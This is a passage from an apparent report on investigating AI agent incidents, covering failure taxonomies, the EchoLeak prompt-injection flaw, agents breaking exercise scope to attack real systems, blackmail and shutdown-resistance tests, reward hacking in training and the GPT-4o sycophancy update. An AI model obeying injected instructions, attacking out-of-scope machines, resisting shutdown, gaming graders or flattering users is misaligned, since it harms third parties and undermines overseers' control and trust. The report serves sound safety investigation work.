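- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action execution:** it writes the right code but leaves out the error handling.

These labels describe visible flaws in what an agent does, and Ezell and colleagues say they do not imply a human-like mind.

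The paper also warns that system and contextual factors can overlap. For example, a reward function is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The paper recommends using whichever category best helps to identify a repair, or both. That is sensible for fixing one agent but awkward for statistics, because two careful analysts could put the same flaw in different categories. The paper does not test how often this would happen.

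Its main text mentions agents with more access to tools than their task needs, but the detailed checklist of factors in the appendix omits this condition. An analyst who worked only from the checklist could miss one of the most obvious latent conditions.

### What outsiders could learn about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Copilot only had to retrieve the email while helping them. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because it found no documented harm to customers. In the OECD's terms, EchoLeak looks more like a hazard than an incident.

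| Factor | Known from public information | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding neither caught the malicious email nor stopped the private data from leaving | How the scaffolding worked and what its limits were |
| Contextual | An attacker could put a request in an inbox that Copilot could read | What sort of email would trigger the flaw |
| Cognitive | Copilot complied with the hidden instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious |

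The system and contextual rows describe two aspects of the same event. Separating them is useful because different people can act on each. Microsoft can improve the filter, and a customer can restrict which messages Copilot reads.

None of the three rows covers the people who decided that an assistant with access to confidential files should also read mail from strangers, or who approved the tests it passed before release. An analyst using HFACS would look for those decisions.

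### The missing levels

HFACS's unsafe acts correspond most closely to the AI version's cognitive errors, but only HFACS separates errors from violations. The AI version puts a model that knowingly breaks a rule under decision-making, along with one that misjudges which instruction takes priority. For EchoLeak, the main open question about the model was which of these had happened. A separate heading for knowing violations would help, although investigators would often have to mark it "unknown".

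The preconditions have counterparts in both of the other groups. Tools and information resemble a pilot's equipment and surroundings, while the model's training replaces the pilot's own limitations. This change is reasonable because an agent's weaknesses are mostly built in and don't vary with fatigue.

The AI version has no real counterpart to supervision and only a partial one to organisational influences. A badly chosen reward counts as a system factor, but the framework has no place to record who chose it, how close the deadline was or whether a colleague objected.

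The Uber crash shows what the three factors can miss. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian would be an error of understanding, the braking design a system factor, and the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk a contextual one. But the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and no subcategory covers that, or Uber's oversight, its safety culture or the state's role. Ezell and colleagues were writing mainly about agents built on language models, so a car is a slightly unfair test. Still, a person who is supposed to approve an agent's actions is in much the same position as that operator. An analyst using only the three factors would have had little reason to address recommendations to anyone except Uber's engineers, whereas the NTSB addressed them to Uber, a federal regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of vehicle administrators.

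*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, keeps the three factors and adds an analysis of organisational decisions. Investigators would ask, for example, whether the interface misled users about what the agent could do and whether workplace routines had normalised over-reliance on the agent.

A simpler repair would be to restore HFACS's two upper levels. "Failure to correct a known problem" would cover a team that saw an agent exceed its limits in testing and released it anyway. "Planned inappropriate operations" would cover a manager who left an agent running all weekend with live credentials and nobody on call. The known-problem category is a good place to begin because Ergai's coders agreed on it well (0.82). Analysts would usually have to fill in these levels at least twice, though, because one organisation often develops the model and another deploys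 it.

New headings won't help much if investigators don't look for evidence to put under them. Ergai notes that most accident reports contain few causes at the top two levels, because investigators seldom examine those levels. A study of Norwegian offshore accidents found the reverse, with an organisational cause in 74 per cent of cases and an unsafe act in only 4 per cent. The gap is so wide that part of it probably comes from where the investigators looked, though oil platforms may also be different.

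### MAST and teams of agents

When several agents share a task, they can also fail each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a classification of such failures called MAST from the transcripts themselves. Six expert annotators examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They grouped the failures they saw and refined the definitions until they could apply them consistently. The result has 14 failure modes in three groups:

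- **System design:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying the agent's assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- **Verification:** stopping too early, checking too little, and checking incorrectly.

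Agreement between the human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, and 0.79 on systems they had not used to develop the categories. A language model doing the same job agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77 with worked examples and 0.58 without them.

Annotators reach agreement figures like 0.88 after a long process of settling differences. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), another classification project, agreement began at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators labelled borderline cases differently. After refinement it rose to between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on what they were labelling. A newcomer using a finished list of categories may well start nearer the low end of these figures.

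Other tests from 2026 found the same pattern as with HFACS. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) had a second annotator label 100 failures by coding agents, and kappa fell from 0.80 with three broad classes to 0.68 with the finest ones. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently marked the step at which each of 536 multi-agent runs went wrong, and all three chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases. But kappa was only 0.374 on whether a run had got stuck or was repeating itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reached 0.85 overall after five rounds, but treats its categories about depth of thinking as less certain. Those failures leave less concrete evidence than, for example, a report that contradicts the agent's own code. Classifications of cognitive errors in agent incidents are likely to be less certain for the same reason.

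How well MAST fits also depends on how the agents are organised. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applied it to single agents and had to drop or reinterpret most of the categories about communication. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that work for different people and keep their information private, and found some failures with no MAST equivalent. A more basic limit for anyone investigating harm is that MAST describes teams that fail at their task. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated fairly well, so most of the modes for misalignment between agents would not capture what was wrong.

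Cemri and colleagues caution that similar symptoms can have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, because it ignored the message, or because the conversation history was lost. A label can therefore help investigators decide where to look next, but it isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Counting causes across many incidents

With enough labelled incidents, researchers can check whether safety tests resemble real failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of 487 agent-related records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered. In one of them, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. A developer who used only InjecAgent would not test for this kind of failure.

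Such counts can easily mislead. In the same registry, among records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions and 54 per cent of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This difference doesn't show that approval steps prevent harm, because nearly all the records in the approval group are flaws that researchers found or demonstrated, which seldom hurt anyone, while the autonomous group has many more failures from real use. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat the figures as failure rates. They also don't report a kappa for agreement between reviewers, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

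Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 ways that the interaction between a person and an agent can break down, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. They had hoped to code more about each deployment, such as whether the agent needed approval, but incident reports rarely recorded such details consistently. They also found 23 relevant incidents in a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over. If that rate holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total.

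Public databases have the EchoLeak problem on a larger scale. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) present a scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and analysts using the scheme mark each cause as known or potential. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that the database hosts several classifications but that nobody has applied any of them to all its incidents. They add that categories based on older technology would now put most incidents under "other", but that every revision makes it harder to compare figures across years.

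Even perfect labels would not show how the causes affected one another. Li and Harris looked for such links in their 523 air force accidents, as Ergai recounts, and found statistical paths from poor organisational decisions through supervision and preconditions to pilots' errors. These paths give some support to Reason's picture. But a path means only that two labels tend to appear in the same accidents, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether one factor caused the other in a particular crash.

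The attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 would get almost the same entries under the three-factor framework: a prompt that wrongly said there was no internet access, a working connection, and bad decision-making. But Anthropic's reruns showed that explicitly stating that the target was real deterred Mythos 5 from its original route, while Opus 4.7 responded to being told that it lacked permission. An engineer working from a database of such entries would not learn that the two models needed different warnings.

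## Flaws in task specifications, prompts and written rules

Neither of those warnings was in the models' original prompts. An investigator tracing an act back to the specification begins by collecting the exact text the model received, including the task, the system prompt and anything the scaffolding added. Some of that text may be false, require something impossible or conflict with another instruction, and important limits may be missing. Such flaws can stay in a prompt for months without causing harm, because most runs never reach a situation where they matter.

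### Tasks that no agent can finish

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. OpenAI looked into this after the attack and found that, across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board where they shared information. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

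(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible, and an agent that finishes quickly has little reason to ask others for help. The ratio therefore can't show whether the impossibility of the tasks mattered or whether any agent stuck for long enough would have done the same. This hardly matters for prevention, because in both cases the agents had work they could not finish, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

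OpenAI also varied how much reasoning each agent could do, and gave some agents far more than its commercial products allow, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe the limits of their environment and eventually join the message board. Because OpenAI set the amounts itself, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between tasks, provided that each amount was tested on a similar mix of tasks. Extra reasoning is useful when a task has a solution, but otherwise it just gives the agent more time to try things its designers never intended.

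Impossible tasks had already caused trouble in training runs two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent reasoned at length and tried unsuccessfully to get around the block. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it, which was the first post on an earlier version of the message board. A developer can look for impossible tasks before anything goes wrong by checking its past results for tasks that no model has solved.

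A task can also become impossible partway through, as happened in two of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated. In one, the internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, although runs in these incidents lasted up to about 34 hours. In the other, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised its mistake and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the scaffolding. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

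An agent therefore needs a working exit, and it helps if the agent uses it early. The internal research model always took the penalty-free exit when it had just lost its target. When the researchers started the rerun later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

Models respond differently to impossible tasks. Anthropic also simulated coding jobs that an agent could not complete without probing or crossing a boundary. The share of runs in which the agent tried to cross the boundary ranged from 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Claude Mythos 5.1.

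### False and missing limits

All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information (the flag) from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Besides the false statement about internet access, the prompts had another flaw, which was that none of them listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could search. One outside partner had built all four exercises, so the flaws in their prompts are better seen as one recurring latent condition than as four separate mistakes.

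The false statement and the missing scope caused different problems. A model that believes it has no internet access can explain every real website it reaches as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 and the internal research model both reasoned this way. When Anthropic reran the part where the internal model weighed the evidence, the model concluded in 75 per cent of the reruns that it was in a simulation.

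Without a stated scope, each model also had to guess what it was allowed to attack. The internal model decided that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company. When the researchers asked what the company's system was, its probabilities averaged 47 per cent for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent for a system built for the exercise and 25 per cent for an unrelated company. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Deleting the false statement would probably not have prevented the two Opus incidents, because neither model relied on the idea of a simulation.

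The evidence is mixed on whether a line about scope would have prevented them. When Anthropic tried reminders of scope on Mythos 5, their effect faded quickly, and after one intervening turn they stopped the model in only 55 per cent of reruns. But the researchers inserted these reminders when the model was already close to doing harm, and a limit that was there from the start might have kept it from getting that far.

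Still, Mythos 5 usually took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercises, which did state a scope but could not be solved within it. The missing scope statement was a flaw, but adding it would not have made the model safe.

### Instructions that conflict or push too hard

A harmless-looking sentence in a prompt can also steer an agent towards harm. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests of 16 models in fictional workplaces, where some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version of the test. Many readers took the results as a sign of self-preservation.

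Hopman and colleagues later removed one sentence from the prompt in a test of this kind. The sentence told the model to analyse its situation and what it implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without it, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's own reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed.

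These results make a strong survival drive a less likely explanation, but a blackmail rate of 18 per cent is still high. Anthropic had also tested a version with no explicit goal and no conflict with the company beyond the threat of replacement, and most models still resorted to blackmail. The deleted sentence accounts for most of the blackmail rate in one prompt, but it can't explain blackmail in prompts that never contained it.

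Newer models may be less sensitive to such wording. *From 8B to frontier* tested 22 models in three scenarios, with instructions ranging from an explicit emphasis on safety to open permission. It concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have substantially reduced the problem in their latest models, though a commenter on the post warns that these models are also very good at detecting tests. Anthropic also advises caution about rates from its own searches for failures, because the scenarios often include details tailored to the models under test, so the rates may not reflect ordinary use.

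A conflict between two instructions can look like self-preservation too, as with the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that behaviour. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes how it built a similar environment and varied the instructions. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warned that its next request would shut it down, so it could obey or finish the task, but not both. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

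| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, which makes the 7 per cent less alarming. Even with the advance instruction, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run, but many of the other failures involved submitting answers early or trying to save them. The model's reasoning in the failed runs regularly mentioned the unfinished task or the risk of losing progress. In 89 per cent of them, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part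 of the puzzle.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the conflict mattered, because the team kept the original instructions and removed only their conflict with the task. Between the 84 and 100 per cent results, the team stated the priority more clearly but also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement may have come from that second change.

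The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Palisade had also tried to state the same priority clearly, but its wording did not eliminate resistance, and it worked less well than the DeepMind team's wording when that team tried it. An investigator who tries one rewording and sees little change should try others before ruling out the prompt as a cause.

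### Grok's changed prompts

A change to a prompt that had been working well can introduce a flaw. Grok had three incidents of this kind in 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed the May incident on an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had violated its internal policies. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, the change had bypassed the normal code review, and xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February. xAI had evidently not stopped staff from making such changes after the February incident.

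In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI traced this to a software update on 7 July that, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, accidentally restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement, which identifies three lines. One stated that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two instructed it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and to write engaging replies that sounded human. None of these lines called for antisemitism, but following all three could lead a chatbot to answer a hateful post in kind.

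Another possible cause is a change to Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed them over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both explanations could be right. To separate their effects, an investigator would give Grok the same posts under all four combinations, with and without the weekend's change and with and without the discarded lines. Testing each change by itself could miss an effect that appears only when both are present.

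The July incident also showed a limit of xAI's promise in May to publish its prompt. Outsiders could check the published text, but the discarded lines reached the model through other code. A file labelled "system prompt" is therefore weaker evidence than a log of what the model actually received.

### Contradictions in developers' written rules

Developers also write general rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Claude's Constitution, and use them in training and testing. These documents are long, and two sensible rules in different chapters can conflict in some situations.

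Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by finding requests that models answer differently. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. After removing near-duplicates, they had more than 300,000 requests.

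Twelve models answered each request, and a grader scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of these scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models were three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

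They then had three of the twelve models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. OpenAI's o3 was both a judge and one of the five models being judged. By majority vote, all five answers were non-compliant or ambiguous for 9.7 per cent of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7 per cent of those with the least. If five very different answers all break the rules, it may be impossible to comply. In one such case, a user asked for information that could be risky but also had legitimate research uses. Refusing conflicted with the rule to assume good intentions, and answering conflicted with the safety rules.

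The measured failure rate depends heavily on the judges. It rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. The three judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules. For example, one judge accepted a home-school science course without evolution because nothing in it was false, while another thought the omission itself made the course inaccurate.

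Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that behaviour is indirect evidence about a document. Outsiders do not know which version of the Model Spec shaped a given model, and models may disagree because their training or abilities differ. Models may also all resolve a contradiction in the same way, in which case this method would never flag it. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition *P* under which it applies and a behaviour *Q* that it requires. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if

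there is a situation *s* in which P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂,

even after taking account of the document's exceptions and examples. They left out conflicts between rules of different authority because the Model Spec already determines which of those prevails.

Comparing every pair of rules would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so the researchers grouped related rules into 32 sets. To report a contradiction within a set, a language model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. This produced 13 candidates, of which human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers instead gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, it returned 16, all wrong. Checking the same 32 sets without requiring this evidence produced 221 candidates, of which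 three were real.

One confirmed contradiction arises when a user asks for comments on a piece of code and wants only the code back. If the code contains a syntax error, fixing it breaks the rule against unrequested changes, while leaving it breaks the rule that code should run. Another arises when an automated system needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires the model to point out the false premise. Xie and colleagues reported all five contradictions to OpenAI, which responded positively and began internal discussions.

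Five contradictions in 405 rules is a small number, but the method compares rules only in pairs, so it would miss a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined. None of the five resembles the conditions behind the attacks of 2026. They could still matter in an agent that edits code or passes text to other software all day without anyone reading each result.

Models also break clear rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against published rules. The best average scores were 84 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79 per cent for GPT-4.1, each tested on its own developer's rules and judged by a model from that developer. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. With failure rates like these, a broken rule is weak evidence that the rule was badly written. To show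 that it was, an investigator needs to find a competing rule or show that the wording has more than one reasonable meaning.

### Correcting the wording and comparing rates

The most direct way to test a suspect prompt is to correct only its wording and resample the agent's behavior. If the rate of the harmful act drops sharply, the flaw contributed heavily in that setting. This test is harder to apply to a developer's general rules, because training has already built their effects into the model's weights. Adding a corrected rule to the prompt is only a rough substitute for training the model on it.

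After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran a broader version of this test, measuring how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Research models usually run with a short, generic system prompt. With a system prompt and harness (OpenAI's word for scaffolding) from the company's commercial products, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

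That is a very large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the harness together. Its report names the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in one passage and ChatGPT's in another. The result therefore shows that the setup around the model matters a great deal, but not how much of the improvement came from the wording. Running the old prompt in the new harness, and the new prompt in the old one, would show how much each change contributed.

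The figure is also relative to a baseline. If the baseline were one run in two, 1 per cent of it would be one run in 200. At that rate, about six of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated in July would still go out of bounds, and they could share what they found with the rest.

The main objection to all such tests is that a clearer prompt may only hide a tendency, which will return under the next unclear one. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued this about shutdown. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent can work out in each new task that it should avoid being shut down. A developer can forbid that behaviour, but the same reasoning will lead to other harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. On this view, perfect compliance shows only that today's models give explicit instructions more weight than such reasoning.

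The post agreed that clearer instructions are "a sticking plaster, not a universal remedy". It aimed to find what caused the behaviour in one environment, and argued that unclear priorities explained the behaviour well enough that it was no longer good evidence of a survival drive. In the discussion, one defender of the work added that an agent which takes its goals from the prompt is much easier to control than one with a fixed goal, because developers can write a general limit and give it priority over every task.

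The debate then moved to whether a general limit would work. The commenter predicted that telling the model to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. The defender agreed, because the model didn't know what the user intended and sometimes mistook the shutdown script for the real test. This concession is important because if an instruction has to name the exact conflict, its author has to foresee it, and the people who wrote the prompts in these incidents did not.

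Investigators can check for masking by testing the corrected prompt in situations its author has not seen. If the harmful behaviour returns, the tendency is in the model, and the better wording has prevented it only in some situations. OpenAI measured its hundredfold reduction on ExploitGym, the same evaluation that produced the attack, so a different set of impossible tasks would be a fairer test of the production prompt.

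## Flaws in training data and rewards

If a harmful tendency persists after investigators correct the prompt, they have to look for its origin in training. This is the hardest place to look because training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, and thousands of examples may each have pushed them slightly in the same direction. There is no single sentence to find and delete, as there can be in a prompt.

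Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, which may come from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a reward signal makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call each task, together with its tools and grader, a training environment. A latent condition can enter at any stage, and later stages may spread it or make it worse.

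Training data may cause a behaviour without resembling it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. Training on such documents could make a model reward hack more or less often. An investigator who searched the data for examples of cheating would have missed these documents.

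Methods for finding flaws in training data and rewards range from reading a log of changes to retraining the model without the suspected flaw. Retraining is more expensive, but it comes closest to proof, whereas reading a log proves little.

### Change logs and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's inquiry into its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 began by looking at what had changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. The changes combined in this update included some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

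OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer two points below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores it one point above. Adding any one of the new signals leaves the frank answer ahead by a point, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by a point, even though each signal looked harmless when tested alone.

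OpenAI first gave a simpler explanation. Its statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, as reposted on its community forum, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, published three days later, is more plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no training runs that isolate the effect of each change. A log of what changed before a behaviour appeared can help identify possible causes, but it can't establish which of them was responsible. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs (2³), and ten changes would take 1,024.

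OpenAI instead went back to the previous version. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback removed the flattery without establishing which change had caused it.

The checks before release had missed the problem too. Automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor test for it because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers.

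If a developer has saved copies of the model after each training stage, investigators can narrow the search by testing them in turn. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The researchers ran 120 prompts 100 times each on copies saved before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Harmful answers rose sharply after that stage, but only when the prompt contained a distractor. The researchers then knew which dataset to examine, but not which examples in it were responsible.

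### Goblins in the training transcripts

Old training transcripts contain what the model tried and what reward it earned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually easy case, because a program could count the behaviour. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblins. A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other:

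(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. During training, the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt and increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the reward encouraged the words, the model's outputs became fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples made the model use the words more widely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of these creatures.

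OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex's prompt. A latent condition in training can affect the next model even after the feature it came from is gone.

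OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, but the evidence is still strong because the favoured words, the measured preference and the rise during training all match. Most harmful behaviours are harder to count than the use of particular words.

### OpenAI's review of its training runs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed reasoning traces, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation attempts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own program's outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent got access to the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface did not let it set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained access it was not supposed to have,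 changed the time and also earned a reward.

The graders in these tasks rewarded the right result without checking how the agent had reached it. Because the interface was faulty, the task became practice at probing for unintended access. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every one as intended.

OpenAI also plotted how often such behaviour occurred. Out-of-bounds probing and cheating in general both rose during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The cheating usually involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply, which a plot of the total alone would not have shown.

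OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, in which working together increased reward. The research model had also trained during the period when agents could use the first, unintended message board. By July, its training had already reinforced leaving notes for other agents.

A rising rate of probing, together with records that it was rewarded, is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour. But the model may also have become better at finding weaknesses without becoming more willing to use them, or later tasks may have contained more faults. The published plot covers only part of the run and shows the rate of probing without the number of opportunities. Counting how often the agent probed when a tool was broken and how often it did so when everything worked would help to distinguish these explanations.

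### Anthropic's search for the source of biased reasoning

Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning that it now blames for much of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. It built 12 simulated scenarios designed to lead models to explain away rules or evidence, and ran each five times on production models going back to the Claude 4 series. A grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was better than older models' averages of about 4.5 to 5.9 but clearly worse than those of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the two newest models.

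Anthropic also used language models to search reinforcement-learning transcripts for cases where the model recognised a constraint, argued for ignoring it and then violated it. In 42 per cent of the flagged cases, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. The table compares the share of training attempts that showed such reasoning with each finished model's score in the scenarios.

| Model | Flagged early in training | Flagged late in training | Average scenario score |
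|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.6 |

The rate did not rise during training for any of these models, which is evidence that reinforcement learning was not steadily rewarding the habit. The mild cases in training also seem to predict the serious ones poorly. Late in training, Opus 5 reasoned this way slightly more often than Mythos 5, yet it scored much better in the scenarios.

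A narrower search covered the excuse Mythos 5 had used in its incident, that nothing it did was real. In about 0.025 per cent of its training attempts, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts this way. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. Within certain tasks of this kind, the rate fell from 0.65 per cent early in training to 0.14 per cent late. Opus 5 finished higher, at 0.21 per cent, so this excuse alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse.

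In training, however, the excuse was correct, since the websites were imitations. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations has biased its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. This bias could be a latent condition even if no grader ever rewarded the excuse. It would also be hard to see in a plot of rates, because the model would learn it from the setting of almost every task.

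Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The rates it published all come from reinforcement learning, so the behavior may have started earlier.

### Data attribution

Data attribution works backwards from a particular output and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The best-known method uses influence functions. They approximate what would have happened if the developer had left one example out and trained the model again, which is far too slow to do for every example. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z′* is

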